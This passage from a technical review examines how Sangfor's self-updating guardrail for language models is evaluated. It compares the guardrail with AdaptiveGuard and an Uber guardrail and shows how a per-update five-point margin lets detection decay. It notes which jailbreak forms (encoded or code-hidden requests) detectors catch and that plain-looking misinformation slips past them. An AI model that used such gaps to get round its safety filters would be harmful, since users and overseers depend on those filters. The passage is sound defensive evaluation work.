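| S-Eval | 93.7 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 94.7 |

The gambling update lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation set by four points, to 73.8, and the next update recovered most of the loss. The release gate covers only the threats from earlier updates, so it would not have blocked an update that caused a much larger drop on these benchmarks.

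### AdaptiveGuard and ordinary-looking threats

A guardrail could also start its own updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that updates when a prompt's internal representation is unusually far from those of both its safe and unsafe training prompts. In the paper's tests, its anomaly detector recognised prompts from ten jailbreak techniques with an F1 of 96.1%. The guardrail needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a new technique. It kept an F1 of about 85% on ordinary prompts.

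All ten techniques change the form of a request, for example by encoding it or hiding it in computer code. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats, its detector flagged neither kind of misinformation, because both read like ordinary statements. AdaptiveGuard therefore never updated on them, and its F1 was 18.8 for territorial misinformation and 70.1 for physical-harm misinformation. For the other four threats, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the new examples. The researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on all the new examples, including those the detector had missed, and it scored between 86 and 95, below Sangfor's guardrail each time.

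AdaptiveGuard's ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, so its detector may partly respond to length. Sangfor's novelty score is also an anomaly detector, but it compares a conversation with individual training examples instead of class averages. This may make it better at finding new topics, though Sangfor's paper doesn't test the score separately. Sangfor's advantage on misinformation may have come mainly from the people who reported and confirmed the threats.

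### How far to trust the results

Sangfor's researchers tested their own product on traffic from its customers. The main test sets are mostly harmful cases that the live guardrail missed and harmless ones it wrongly flagged, all kept out of training. These sets can show whether an update fixes known failures, but they do not give the error rates on ordinary traffic.

If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the gambling test's 1.5% false positive rate held for all traffic, about 94% of the guardrail's blocks would be wrong because of the base-rate effect described earlier. The false positive rate on real traffic is probably much lower, since many of the harmless test cases are deliberately confusing, but the paper doesn't report it.

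The final version also beat eight static guardrails, with up to nine billion parameters, on all six threats. This is unsurprising because only Sangfor's guardrail had trained on those threats. Its results on the published attacks are better evidence that it generalizes.

The scores in the paper also appear to come from the same tests that decided each release. If a version passed partly by luck, its published score is too high. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer arrangement at Uber. Staff use one set of errors to propose a change and another to test it, and they don't split near-duplicates or attacks from the same campaign between the two sets. The new version then runs silently before a limited release, and an independent reviewer must approve every release.

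Uber's guardrail also rarely needs retraining. It compares each request with a written list of what the agent is for, and staff edit the list when the agent or the attacks change. In Pal and colleagues' benchmark, one revision raised detection of out-of-scope requests from 83.3% to 93.5%, while wrongly blocked requests stayed below 4%. This approach handles policy changes well, but it suits only agents whose purpose is narrow enough to write down.

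Sangfor's system handles only single requests or exchanges, so the results don't cover attacks spread over a conversation. Two months is also too short to show whether attackers will adapt to the updates or whether small losses will accumulate.

### How permitted losses could add up

Sangfor's gate allows each earlier threat to lose up to five F1 points per update, measured against the previous version. Each new version then becomes the standard for the next. After n further updates, the gate would still accept a score of

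original F1 − 5n

The classical Chinese score was 96.7 after its own update, and five more updates followed. The gate would have allowed it to fall to 71.7, below the 72.7 that v0 scored before any training on that threat. It actually fell by only 0.4 points, and no threat lost more than about 0.8 in any update.

A five-point drop can also hide a large rise in missed attacks. This table starts from the gambling result and assumes that false positives stay at six:

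| Further updates | Lowest F1 allowed | Harmful cases missed, out of 357 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 93.6 | about 38 |
| 2 | 88.6 | about 68 |
| 3 | 83.6 | about 96 |
| 4 | 78.6 | about 122 |
| 5 | 73.6 | about 146 |

Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it with the same five-point margin, applied to sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one model to the next. When the approval rule compared each model only with the last approved one, both measures declined steadily. Rules that compared each model with every earlier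 approved version limited the decline. The researchers deliberately made the proposed models worse, so the simulation shows that this decline can happen but not how often it does.

Sangfor could fix its gate by comparing each threat's score with the best score of any released version. The classical Chinese score could then never fall below 91.7. Comparing only with the first version would be weaker, because an update could undo later improvements and still pass. The gate should also set a fixed minimum for each general benchmark and limit missed attacks separately from F1.
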